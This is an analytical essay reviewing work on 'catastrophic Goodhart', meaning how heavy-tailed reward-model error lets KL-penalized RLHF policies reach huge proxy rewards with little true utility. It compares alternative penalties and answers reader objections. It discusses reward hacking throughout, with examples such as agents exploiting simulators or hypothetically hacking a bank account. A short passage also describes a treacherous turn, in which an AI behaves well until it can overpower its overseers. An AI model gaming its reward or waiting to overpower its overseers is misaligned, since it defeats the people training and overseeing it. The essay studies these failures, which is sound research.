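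The paper's formal statement of Theorem 4 omits the independence assumption, although the section's title and the introduction both include it. The statement is false without it. Let V be standard normal and let X = −2V. Both are light-tailed, V has no upper bound, and U = −V has a continuous distribution, so every stated condition holds. But the best policy under the KL penalty lowers V to an average of −1/β.

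A formula that Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved for the tilted policy covers both cases. Written for V, it is

gain in average V = Cov(V, e^(U/β)) / E[e^(U/β)],

with the covariance and the average taken under the base policy. If X and V are independent, the factor e^(X/β) cancels and the covariance that remains is positive. If they are dependent, the gain can have either sign. The formula requires a finite denominator, so it cannot describe a heavy-tailed proxy reward.

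The printed proof has a gap of its own. It takes c(β) to be the median proxy reward under the best policy, splits the average of V into the halves below and above that median, and bounds the upper half from below by the overall average. This gives

E[V] ≥ ½ · E[V | U < c(β)] + ½ · E[V].

Kwa and colleagues then take limits and conclude that the right-hand side is infinite because its second term is. But that term is half of the quantity they want to prove infinite, so the proof assumes its conclusion. Rearranging the inequality shows only that the overall average is at least the average of the lower half. The factorization still proves the theorem under suitable conditions.

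Those conditions have to exclude exponential tails. Let V be standard normal and let X be an independent exponential error with mean 1, which counts as light-tailed. The average of e^(X/β) is finite only when β is above 1, so when β is 1 or less there is no best policy, and the limit in the theorem does not exist. As β falls towards 1, the average error goes to infinity. At β = 1.1 the average error is 11 and the average true utility is 0.91, and at β = 1.01 they are 101 and 0.99. Average true utility stays below 1, the same ceiling as under threshold selection with exponential error. The argument above holds if the tails of X and V both fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

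### Existence and training

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that certain policies exist, but not that training would find them or even that they score higher on the objective than other policies.

With a heavy-tailed U, the penalized objective E[U] − β · KL has no maximum. For any policy, another one scores higher, and some high-scoring policies also have high true utility V. If the error X is independent of V and β stays fixed, improving V still increases the objective, because the objective splits into a part for V and a part for X. If V is standard normal, the V part is largest when V averages 1/β, whatever the policy does about error. A policy that combines rare, extremely high-reward responses with better ordinary responses therefore beats one that has the rare responses without improving the ordinary ones. This advantage is small compared with the gains from making the rare rewards even larger,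 so an imperfect optimizer might neglect it. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They think it more likely that reward and divergence both go to infinity than that the divergence vanishes. If both go to infinity, true utility might also rise without limit.

Responses with extremely high scores are also hard to find. With a 1/t³ tail, the highest score among a million samples from the base policy is typically around 100, and a score of 1,000 or more occurs about once in a billion samples. An algorithm that learns from its own samples can't reinforce one of these responses until it has produced it.

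Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that the difficulty goes beyond sampling. They studied policy gradient, the family of methods that developers use for RLHF, in a simplified model with exact gradients, so that every possible output affects every update. In the simplest version, the logit of an output, the number from which the model computes its probability, grows at a rate equal to

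(current probability of the output) × (its reward minus the average reward).

An output with a probability of one in a billion and a reward 1,000 above the average gets a push of one millionth. An output with a probability of 1% and a reward 1 above the average gets a push ten thousand times larger. Shang and colleagues showed that if two reward functions differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start of training, training on either leads to nearly the same policy.

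Their theorem does not rule out catastrophic Goodhart. It assumes rewards between −1 and 1 and has no KL term, and its requirement that a response be "improbable enough" becomes exponentially stricter as training gets longer. Real training can also approach extreme responses in stages, because a small change that raises the reward makes larger changes of the same kind less rare. One training run by Kwa and colleagues, with an artificial heavy-tailed error, reached enormous proxy rewards.

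Measurements on ordinary reward models also show a gap between the best possible policies and the ones training finds. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task, using only samples from the base model. Best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, but PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. So did DPO, which trains directly on people's preferences between responses. If training falls this far short on ordinary rewards, the existence of an extreme policy is weak evidence that training would find it.

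### Where Kwa and colleagues expect failure

Even so, Kwa and colleagues expect catastrophic Goodhart in several situations where developers rely on a KL penalty.

One objective applies a bounded function to the average reward, such as σ(E[U]) − KL, where σ is the logistic function and never exceeds 1. (The paper prints a plus sign before the KL term, evidently a slip.) Once the average reward is large, σ is almost flat, and only reducing the divergence can improve the objective noticeably. The policy with an average reward of 15 and a divergence of 0.0003 nats already scores 0.9997. Any policy that scores above 0.999 must have a divergence below 0.001, which limits the average of a standard normal V to 0.045. The existence result is therefore enough to show that every near-optimal policy under this objective is close to useless. The argument fails if a developer instead applies σ to each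 response's score, because the reward is then bounded, rare, very high scores add almost nothing to the average, and Theorem 1 no longer applies.

In the second situation, which is closer to practice, developers cap the divergence or adjust β to meet a target. Theorem 2 then puts an upper limit on true utility, and Kwa and colleagues think average true utility would probably end up near the base policy's. They reason from a toy model in which the AI can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how severe the hacks are. More severe hacks raise the proxy reward but also increase divergence, so the AI has to compensate by hacking less often or lowering quality. When most of the reward already comes from hacking, lowering quality reduces the reward much less than hacking less often would.

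For example, suppose true utility V is standard normal, the error X is independent of V and has a 1/x³ tail, and the KL divergence is capped at 2 nats. If the policy used all 2 nats to improve quality, average true utility would rise by 2. But the policy can also hack the proxy by making errors above 1,000 more likely. A nat used for hacking adds about 80 points of proxy reward, while the last nat used for quality adds less than one. The policy that maximizes proxy reward hacks in 11% of responses and gains about 170 points, but its average true utility is only about 0.012. More severe hacks would push that average closer to zero.

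This is the opposite of what happens with a fixed β. Holding the divergence at 2 nats in this example requires a β of about 80, and the best average for V is then only 1/80. The common practice of adjusting β to meet a target therefore removes the incentive to improve V that a small fixed β would preserve. The calculation still assumes that training finds the best split, which Kwa and colleagues do not prove.

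Their last reason applies to any method that makes the average proxy reward very large. They cite a 2021 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited, so pushing a proxy to an extreme uses up resources that the true goal needs. True utility could then fall below its starting value. This requires error and quality to trade off against each other. Theorems 1 to 3 allow this form of dependence, but Theorem 4 has to exclude it.

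## Dependent error and other penalties

Theorems 4, 5 and 6 all assume that the error X is independent of the true utility V. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum post of May 2024, calls this assumption the weakest part of the 2023 argument, and Kwa and colleagues concede in the paper that real reward models seem to violate it. Developers who want some assurance that optimization helps therefore need either a weaker assumption about how error relates to utility or a different penalty.

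### Unbiased error is not enough

A natural substitute for independence is to require that the error be light-tailed and average zero at every value of V. A comment under Thomas's 2023 post gives a counterexample, which Kwa and colleagues repeat in a footnote. In it, V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The evaluator's scores are therefore noisy for ordinary responses but exact for unusually good or bad ones.

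A response can pass a high threshold t in two ways. Its true utility V can be at least t, with a probability that falls like e^(−t²/2), or V can lie in the noisy band while the error X supplies the rest. The second probability falls only like e^(−t²/8), because X has twice the standard deviation of V. At t = 10, the two probabilities are about 8 in 10²⁴ and 4 in 10 million, so nearly every response that passes has a true utility of at most 1.

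Within the band, the density of V among the responses that pass is roughly proportional to

e^(−v²/2) · e^(−(t − v)²/8).

Expanding the square gives a factor of e^(tv/4), which for large t concentrates V at the upper edge of the band. The average of V is 0.36 at t = 5, 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100, and its limit is 1. If the error had variance 4 everywhere and were independent of V, the average at t = 100 would be about 20. The comment incorrectly gives the limit as 0, with an "I think", and the footnote repeats the value without the hedge. The example still shows that removing the error from the best and worst responses makes hard selection much less useful.

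Small changes to the example give very different results. If the noisy band runs from −3 to −2, the average of V tends to −2, so unbiased, light-tailed error can leave the selected responses worse than unselected ones. If the band stays at [−1, 1] but the noise has a variance below 1, a large V becomes the more likely cause of a high score, and the average of V grows without limit.

Training with a KL penalty also fails in the original example. The best policy reweights responses by e^(U/β), and inside the band the noise multiplies the average weight by e^(2/β²). As β falls, that factor outgrows any contribution from outside the band, where scores are exact, and V again concentrates at 1. At β = 0.1 the average true utility is 0.89, compared with 10 under independent error of the same variance.

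### Which dependence is harmless

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the general effect of dependence under a KL penalty. It splits the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part, and shows that the spurious part adds an extra factor to the reweighting. For U = X + V, the density of V after training is proportional to

f_V(v) · e^(v/β) · m(v),

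where f_V is the density of V under the base policy and m(v) is the base policy's average of e^(X/β) among responses with true utility v. Independence makes m constant, so it cancels. Otherwise training favours the levels of quality at which the error is most variable, even if the error averages zero at all of them.

An appendix to the same work gives a two-point example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable responses even though the reward looks predictive before training. For a similar case, suppose half of the base policy's responses are good, with V = 1 and no error, and half are bad, with V = 0 and an error of +3 or −3 at equal odds. Good responses score higher on average. With β = 10, training raises the share of good responses slightly, to 51%. With β = 1, the share falls to 21%, because training moves most of the probability to the bad responses that score 3.

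Theorem 4 still holds without independence if the factor m(v) is finite and never decreases as v rises. Tilting then multiplies the odds of V < c against V > c + 1 by at most e^(−1/β), as it does under independence, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. But this condition requires the reward model to overrate good responses at least as much as bad ones. In the comment with the counterexample, success with light-tailed error similarly depends on "a commensurate overestimate" at high and low V. A reward model that scores excellent responses very accurately and poor ones erratically fails the condition, although most developers would regard its accuracy on excellent responses as a strength.

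Dependence can also help: if error were greatest among excellent responses, training would favour them more than their quality alone would justify. In a comment under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one of its authors expects error in practice to be heavier-tailed than utility and to be related to it, so that the result depends mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely high error are. The author is not optimistic about outcomes whose utility "we overestimated" by 10 trillion points.

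### Jointly normal error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a tail condition much like that of the 2023 posts. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, so M, G and ξ correspond to U, V and X. They study how the correlation between the measure and the goal changes as selection on the measure intensifies. They call Goodhart's law weak if over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful.

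The correlation between proxy reward and true utility among selected responses can vanish without catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose X and V are independent standard normals. Among responses with a proxy reward U of at least 10, the average true utility V is 5.1, but the correlation between U and V is only about 0.13. As the threshold rises, the correlation tends to zero while the average utility goes to infinity. Responses that pass a high threshold have nearly equal proxy rewards, so proxy reward is little help in identifying the best of them, even though their average utility is high.

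El-Mhamdi returned to the problem without the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), which concludes that dependence between the goal and the discrepancy does not change the nature of the effect if both are light-tailed. The theorem covers only jointly normal pairs in which the goal has the larger variance, so it does not contradict the counterexample, though the broader conclusion seems to. Majka and El-Mhamdi presented the work at an ICML workshop on models of human feedback, and cite the NeurIPS paper but not the forum posts.

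A short calculation shows why those conditions matter. If X and V are jointly normal with mean zero, then

E[V | U = u] = u · (Var(V) + Cov(X, V)) / Var(U).

The covariance is at least minus the product of the two standard deviations. If V has the larger variance, that product is smaller than Var(V), so the slope is positive and a higher score always means higher expected quality. The counterexample to the printed Theorem 4, X = −2V, is jointly normal, but its error has four times the variance of V.

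The footnote's example violates both conditions. The overall variance of its error is about 2.7, and the pair is not jointly normal, because a jointly normal error would have the same variance at every level of V. The second violation causes the problem, and without joint normality, an error variance below that of V does not prevent it. If the noisy band shrinks to [0, 0.1], the overall variance of the error drops to 0.16, well below that of V, but hard selection still drives the average of V to 0.1.

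### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, change the penalty and assume much less about the error. They require only that the proxy reward and true utility have a positive correlation r under the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with lower true utility than under the base policy. One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two correlate well when everyone drives normally. A policy trained on average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely but the cars on the ramps are stuck indefinitely.

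Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

The chi-squared divergence is the average, under the trained policy, of the ratio of new to old probability, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. For the policies in Theorem 1, the chi-squared divergence is much larger. With the 1/t³ tail, c = 10 and t = 1,000, the construction raises the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The ratio for those scores is 10 million and its logarithm is only 16, so the KL divergence is 0.15 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

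The chi-squared divergence limits how far the average error can rise. Let μ be the average error under the base policy. Then

E_π[X] − μ = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1) · (X(y) − μ),

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the right-hand side is at most √(χ² · Var(X)). The argument needs neither independence nor light tails, only a finite variance.

If the probability that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, the error has a variance of 0.75, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise the average error by at most 0.87. Limiting the chi-squared divergence also removes the incentive to look for ever more severe hacks. At a fixed divergence of 1, making scores above 100 more common adds about 0.15 to the average reward, while making scores above 1,000 more common adds about 0.05. At a fixed KL divergence, the gain instead grows with the severity of the hack.

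The protection disappears if the variance is infinite. A tail of 1/x^1.5 still has a finite mean, but the same divergence of 1 then allows a gain of about 30 points from scores above 10,000, and the gain grows without limit as the hacks become more extreme.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the inequality into a guarantee about true utility. Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average proxy reward and true utility, and σ_U and σ_V their standard deviations under the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

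ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · ( ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

To see why, we can measure U and V in standard deviations from their means. Then U equals r times V plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with V and has variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much of the rise in U can come from the remainder, so the rest must come from V.

The theorem suggests maximizing E[U] − λ√χ², with λ = σ_U · √(1 − r²). If the error is independent of V, this λ is the standard deviation of the error. Under this objective, the policy in the 1/x³ example that gains 15 points at a divergence of 100,000 scores about −260, while the base policy, with its average reward set to zero, scores 0.

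A positive bound is a proof that true utility has improved, but the theorem does not promise that any policy achieves one, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that an improvement is hard to guarantee in general. Text generation is a favourable case, because a language model can in principle produce any distribution over responses. Suppose it multiplies the probability of each response by

1 + s · (U − E[U]),

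with s small enough that no factor is negative. True utility then rises by exactly s · Cov(U, V), which is positive whenever r is. This works for the footnote's counterexample too, at least approximately, since its unbiased error leaves Cov(U, V) equal to 1. For small steps away from the base policy, a positive correlation is therefore enough.

A weak chi-squared penalty gives no such assurance. Once s is too large for every factor to stay positive, the best policy drops all responses whose proxy reward is below some threshold and weights the others by how far they exceed it. With standard normal V and independent 1/x³ error, a threshold of 100 gives an average proxy reward of about 300 but an average true utility of about 0.02, much as threshold selection does. That policy's divergence is about 4 million, so a moderately strong penalty would prevent this failure, but developers still have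 to choose the strength. The formula for λ depends on r, which they can estimate only by measuring true utility on a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

### What the experiments with chi-squared found

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a model of insulin dosing for diabetes, a small grid world, and RLHF. In the RLHF test, a larger and more robust reward model stood in for true utility, and a smaller one served as the proxy. For each penalty, they report the median true reward over five training runs at the best strength they tried.

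| RLHF policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

The results favour chi-squared only slightly. The gap of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs. Chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and chi-squared worked over a wider range of penalty strengths. Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one, so the experiment does not show a KL penalty failing in the way Theorem 1 allows. Choosing the best strength also required the true reward, which developers don't have during ordinary training.

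In the other environments, the choice of what to compare mattered more. RLHF penalizes differences between the actions two policies would take in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions that the policies actually encounter. In the insulin simulator, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually push glucose levels far outside the healthy range, even though each individual choice looks normal. A chi-squared penalty on actions left the true reward at −74.8 thousand, no better than the base policy's −72.6 thousand, while the same penalty on occupancy measures raised it to −47.6 thousand.

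For a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, the two comparisons are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use. Kwa and colleagues point out that occupancy measures alone do not solve their problem, because KL divergence has the same weakness whichever distributions it compares.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposed chi-squared regularization independently of the heavy-tail argument. It concerns learning directly from a fixed set of human preferences, which may contain too few examples of some responses to judge them. Its guarantees assume bounded rewards, so the case for penalizing large probability ratios does not depend on heavy tails.

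Kwa praised Theorem 5.1 in a later comment under Thomas's post, but considered it restrictive in practice. A policy under a chi-squared penalty can't become exponentially more likely than the base policy to reach any particular state, so Kwa expects the method to be useful mainly when the base policy is already capable. If a base policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts and developers want it to succeed half the time, the change has a KL divergence of about 6 nats, which is small enough to allow, but a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000. The divergence depends only on the probabilities, so a penalty strong enough to prevent a rare hack from becoming common also prevents the same increase in a rare skill.

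### Rényi divergence and capped ratios

KL and chi-squared divergence both belong to a family that the Rényi divergence describes. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π(y)^α / π₀(y)^(α−1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence D_α becomes KL divergence. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, a limit on D_α also limits the average error if the moment of order α/(α − 1), the average of |X| raised to that power, is finite under the base policy.

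| Limit on | What has to be finite for the error | Power-law tails 1/x^k it controls |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | average of e^(λX) for some λ > 0 | none |
| Rényi divergence, α = 1.5 | third moment | k > 3 |
| Chi-squared divergence | variance | k > 2 |
| Rényi divergence, α = 4 | moment of order 4/3 | k > 4/3 |
| Largest probability ratio | mean | k > 1 |

Zhang and colleagues derived an explicit bound for tails of the form e^(−x^θ). If the Rényi divergence D_α is held to a fixed limit, for any order α above 1, the average reward can exceed the base policy's by at most a constant times (D_α + C)^(1/θ), plus another constant, where C depends on α and θ. For θ = 1/2, the bound grows with the square of the divergence. It stays finite where the KL bound is infinite, but unlike the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, it does not shrink to zero as the trained policy approaches the base policy. It also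 does not cover power-law tails. Because the bound applies to the proxy reward, a policy that satisfies it may still have gained no true utility. Mroueh had earlier found that Rényi divergence gives tighter control than KL if the tails of the trained policy are also known.

The best policy under a Rényi limit has an instructive form. Zhang and colleagues show that it gives zero probability to responses below some threshold and multiplies the probability of the others by a factor proportional to

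(U − threshold)^(1/(α − 1)).

For α = 2, a response 1,000 points above the threshold gets 1,000 times the factor of a response 1 point above it. Under exponential tilting with β = 1, the ratio would be e^999. Extreme rewards have less influence because a power replaces the exponential. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation instead, but it only removes low scores.

The strictest member of the family caps the ratio itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* recommends this cap as an alternative to a KL penalty and compares it to a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of the base policy's options instead of taking the best one. The comparison is close because, if no response may become more than κ times as likely as before, the policy with the highest average proxy reward makes the top 1/κ of responses κ times as likely and drops the rest, which is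 threshold selection with the threshold set by κ.

The 2023 results therefore apply. In the earlier example with power-law error, loosening the cap from 10 to a million lowers average true utility from about 1.3 to 0.03. The post's claim that a cap still yields positive utility is correct in this setting, but a loose cap yields very little. Without independence, true utility can fall, but a policy within the cap causes on average at most κ times as much harm as the base policy.

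For language models, it matters whether the cap applies to whole responses or to tokens. In the 18-token example above, the policy from Theorem 3 makes one extreme text 10 trillion times as likely, yet makes no single token more than 10 times as likely. A cap of 10 would therefore rule out that policy if it applied to the whole response, but not if it applied to each token.

All of these penalties rely on the base policy's probabilities to indicate which actions are safe. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* argues that this can fail for a reason unrelated to the tails of the reward. Language models imitate people by prediction, and when the training data don't settle what a trusted person would do in an unfamiliar situation, a predictor has to give some probability to actions the person would never take. The paper proves that if the base policy is a Bayesian predictive model of a trusted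 policy, a KL constraint to it does not reliably control an advanced agent. A chi-squared penalty or a cap makes it harder to make a rare action common, but neither would correct a base policy that already gives a harmful action too much probability.

### Bounded rewards

Developers can also leave the KL penalty alone and change the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed proxy reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in its strict sense. The simplest method is clipping, which replaces every score above some level B with B. A smooth function that flattens out at high scores has a similar effect and keeps responses in the same order. Best-of-n sampling would therefore choose the same response as before, but KL-penalized training would no longer push the model toward extreme scores.

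Even when the proxy reward is clipped, average true utility can stay low however weak the KL penalty becomes. An example is the earlier case of standard normal V and independent 1/x³ error, with the proxy reward clipped at 10. As β goes to zero, the best policy produces only responses that reach the clip, in their original proportions. This is the same as threshold selection at t = 10, which gave an average true utility of only 0.31. Theorem 4 does not apply because the remaining error, though light-tailed, now depends on V: an excellent response and a mediocre one get the same score if both reach the clip.

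Whether clipping is harmless depends on what the large rewards represent. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues cite this as a case in which developers can transform the reward without ill effect, because it was not the true objective. Their counterexample is the stock-trading system, whose true objective is itself heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward removes the system's incentive to account for the size of a very large gain or loss. Suppose a strategy earns $1 million a day for 99 days and loses $200 million on the hundredth. It loses about $1 million a day on average, but if developers clip the daily reward at $1 million in either direction, it appears to earn $980,000 a day.

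## What changed between the versions, and what readers and reviewers prompted

The May 2023 posts, the May 2024 post and the November 2024 paper share the central claim that the tail of the error largely determines whether optimizing a flawed proxy is worthwhile. They differ in their definitions of optimization and their assumptions about the error.

| | May 2023 | May 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
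| Model of optimization | Threshold selection | KL penalty | KL penalty, with threshold selection as an alternative |
| Error in the failure result | Subexponential and independent of V | Makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed; may depend on V | Same as May 2024; the 2023 result is secondary |
| Error in the success result | Independent, with a tail lighter than any exponential | Independent and light-tailed | Both earlier versions |
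| V in the success result | Finite mean, no upper bound | Light-tailed | Light-tailed and unbounded under a KL penalty; as in 2023 for thresholds |
| Evidence on reward models | None | Highest scores of two models | A section of measurements and two artificial experiments |
| Remedies | An evaluator with light-tailed errors | A bounded reward or a cap on probability ratios | A light-tailed or bounded reward, with a warning about clipping |
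| Main application | Selecting AI-written alignment proposals | RLHF and agents that act in the world | RLHF |

### From a prediction to an existence result

The move to a KL penalty also changed the kind of conclusion. In Thomas's model, the threshold fixes which outcomes pass, so Theorem 5 predicts what happens as the threshold rises. A policy under a KL penalty can raise its proxy reward in many ways, and Corollary 1 shows only that some of them leave true utility V unchanged. This conclusion is weaker, but it no longer requires the error to be independent of V.

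Kwa and colleagues kept the 2023 theorems but moved them to the end of the theory section, as evidence that the importance of tails is "not just a quirk of KL divergence", though this evidence covers only independent error. In a footnote, they suggest that threshold selection could model a satisficing agent, which picks at random among acceptable actions.

### Corrections to the theorems

The bound on light-tailed utility is Theorem 3 in the 2024 post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, and Theorem 2 in the paper. The result about language-model policies changed from Theorem 2 in the post to Theorem 3 in the paper.

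The paper also corrects the bound. In the post's version, if V has a finite average under the base policy, the average of V goes to zero as the KL divergence does. That is true only if the base policy's average is zero. If its responses are worth 5 on average, responses from policies very close to it are also worth about 5 on average. Kwa and colleagues state instead that the difference between the new policy's average and the base policy's average goes to zero.

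Theorem 4 gained the condition that V is unbounded. Without it the theorem is false, because if V never exceeds 1, training cannot raise its average above 1. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* had already required V to have "no upper bound" in the threshold version. That wording is more exact, because a V equal to minus an exponential variable is unbounded, but only from below, and its average can never exceed zero.

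The formal statement of Theorem 4 omits independence in both the 2024 post and the paper, so the revision added one missing condition and left the other out. In the post's abstract, the success result applies to error that is "light-tailed and independent of V", but in the abstracts of the ICML workshop version and the final paper, Kwa and colleagues mention only the light tails. Without independence, the claim is false, as the earlier example X = −2V shows.

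### Evidence and remedies

In the 2024 post, the only evidence on real reward models is that the highest scores from models with about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters were below 100. A maximum alone is weak evidence about a tail, because with the 1/x³ tail from the earlier examples, a batch of 100,000 samples would also stay below 100 about nine times in ten. The paper adds the further evidence promised in the post, in a section that plots the distribution of scores and searches for high-scoring inputs. The smaller model in the paper has 1.4 billion parameters, rather than about 0.5 billion.

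The post also said that its authors might study environments where the outcome of an action depends partly on chance. The paper has no result for such environments, and Theorem 3 still requires deterministic transitions. This restriction matters most for agents that trade or negotiate, since their actions have uncertain outcomes.

The advice on prevention became more cautious. The 2024 post recommended either a bounded reward or a cap on probability ratios. In the paper, Kwa and colleagues dropped the cap and the discussion of quantilizers, and wrote only that other kinds of regularization might give guarantees. They kept the bounded reward but added the stock-trading example as a warning.

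They also added a claim that neither earlier version makes, that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. This is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it. If the proxy reward is light-tailed and correlates positively with V, optimizing it under a strong KL penalty raises the policy's average V by about Cov(U, V)/β. The penalty and the correlation together are therefore enough to explain a modest improvement.

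### What the paper left out

The paper drops the 2023 advice about alignment plans, which Thomas had connected to a disagreement among the alignment researchers John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike over whether evaluating alignment proposals is much easier than generating them. The evaluator in the paper is a reward model, and the paper reports measurements of reward models. The argument was originally applied to people who judge research plans, but nobody in this line of work has measured their errors.

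The paper also omits most of the 2024 post's examples of heavy tails. The post's list includes hydrology, the sensors that robots use to navigate, and agents that exploit a physics simulator to produce values thousands of times larger than normal. It also includes a hypothetical agent trained to maximize its expected wealth, whose best policy might involve a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account or causing hyperinflation, outcomes that would do little to benefit its operators. The paper keeps only financial returns, so its warning about future reward models rests mostly on the general observation that heavy tails are common.

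The paper also omits an earlier passage distinguishing catastrophic Goodhart from a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it has a good chance of overpowering the people who oversee it. The policies in Theorem 1 look similar from outside, because they behave normally almost all the time and very rarely do something extreme. But an AI planning a treacherous turn knows its situation, has a goal other than the one its developers trained it on, and acts when it is most likely to succeed. The policies in Theorem 1 need none of this. They produce outputs that earn high reward, and how often they do so depends on the trade-off between reward and divergence.

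### Objections to independence

Readers of the 2023 post objected most often to the assumption that error is independent of quality. One argued that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. For example, smiles are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial smiling faces than people. An expert who can ordinarily judge alignment proposals fairly well may misjudge one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reader did not expect such errors to resemble independent noise.

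The post had already acknowledged the weakness these readers raised. A moderator who selected the post for promotion on LessWrong also asked for results under other assumptions, with independence as the example. Thomas agreed that independence was a strong assumption but expected similar results to hold under much weaker ones.

Another reader asked when independence would realistically arise. One of the authors replied that some features of a plan, such as a solution to the problem of shutting an AI down safely, both raise its rating and make it better. Other features, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. If the two kinds of feature vary separately, error and quality are independent. The reader suspected that this reasoning was circular, and that the authors had chosen independence because it produces Goodhart's law. The author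 denied this but admitted that, because the proof "was a huge pain", they had also wanted to publish without more complications.

The same reader proposed an alternative in passing, a joint density for error and quality proportional to

exp(−(a·x² + b·v²)^c).

The reader offered it as a gut instinct, but it is a strong objection. The curves of equal density are ellipses for every c, so they never switch from convex to concave as they do in the independent case. If a = b and the proxy reward is 100, the most likely combination is x = v = 50, the point on the line x + v = 100 closest to the origin. This holds however heavy the tails are.

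Now let a = 1/4, b = 1 and c = 1/4. The error then has a tail close to e^(−√(x/2)) and true utility V has one close to e^(−√v), so V's tail is lighter by a factor that grows faster than any power of t. Every condition of Theorem 5 holds except independence. If we measure the error in units of 2, the joint density is circularly symmetric, so the average V at a given proxy reward is exactly one fifth of that reward. Harder selection therefore increases true utility without limit, even though the error is heavy-tailed and uncorrelated with V.

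The tails don't determine the outcome here because error and quality share a scale, so a response with an extreme error is likely to be extreme in quality too. The author who replied thought this less natural than independence, because a feature that tricks raters into approval probably has no huge effect on quality. That seems right for tricks, but Thomas's caveat was that ambitious plans vary more in quality and are also harder to evaluate, which is an example of a shared scale.

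Corollary 1 addresses the objection about manipulation because it holds regardless of how error and quality are related. It does not cover the elliptical example, in which V is also heavy-tailed. A reader of the 2024 post asked about that case, and one of the authors replied that the average of V could be anything. The reader concluded that without independence the theory could justify almost any outcome.

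The reader also asked why error should have the heavier tail. The author cited how common Goodhart's law is and the examples of agents that get very high rewards by exploiting flaws in their environment. The author argued that most metrics work only because people notice and fix them when they stop tracking the goal. A continually updated reward model as capable as the policy might have errors smaller than V. This argument rests on experience, and none of the three versions contains a measurement that would test it.

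### Selection as a model of training

One reader of the 2023 post raised a different objection, that training does not work like selection. The reader objected to treating selection as the default when, according to the post itself, gradient-based training has many biases of its own.

One author replied that those biases would help only if developers engineered them to favour quality over error. The author also took rough equality between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling as the null hypothesis, citing the overoptimization study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which both methods gained and then lost true utility at the same relative rate. But the study is weak support when tails are very heavy, the case most important to the theory, because the difficulty of finding extreme responses during training could then make the two methods differ a great deal.

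Another reader worried that raters might mark down papers for being written by an AI. If so, an AI-written paper that still gets a high rating must differ from ordinary highly rated papers, and the usual link between rating and quality may not hold for it. Readers disagreed about which of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories this belongs to, but the category matters less to the theorems than which outputs the error is measured on. The theorems concern the distribution of error among the base policy's own outputs, and lowering all of those outputs' ratings equally changes nothing. The problem arises when developers estimate the error from human-written papers and assume it is the same for AI-written ones.

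The KL version answers the objection only in part, because it analyses the objective that developers actually use but not the training process.

### Averaging several raters

One reader suggested a simple remedy: average many independent evaluations so that the central limit theorem smooths out the heavy tail. But the reader doubted that the evaluations could be truly independent, since people who rate the same thing tend to make the same mistakes.

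Even with independent raters, averaging would not make the tail light. The central limit theorem describes the middle of the distribution, and one enormous error can still pull up the average. If each rater's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, a single rater's error exceeds 100 once in a million cases. The average of ten errors exceeds 100 about once in 100 million cases, mainly when one of them exceeds about 1,000. Averaging makes such errors a hundred times rarer, but the tail still falls like 1/x³, so Theorem 5 still applies if V is normal.

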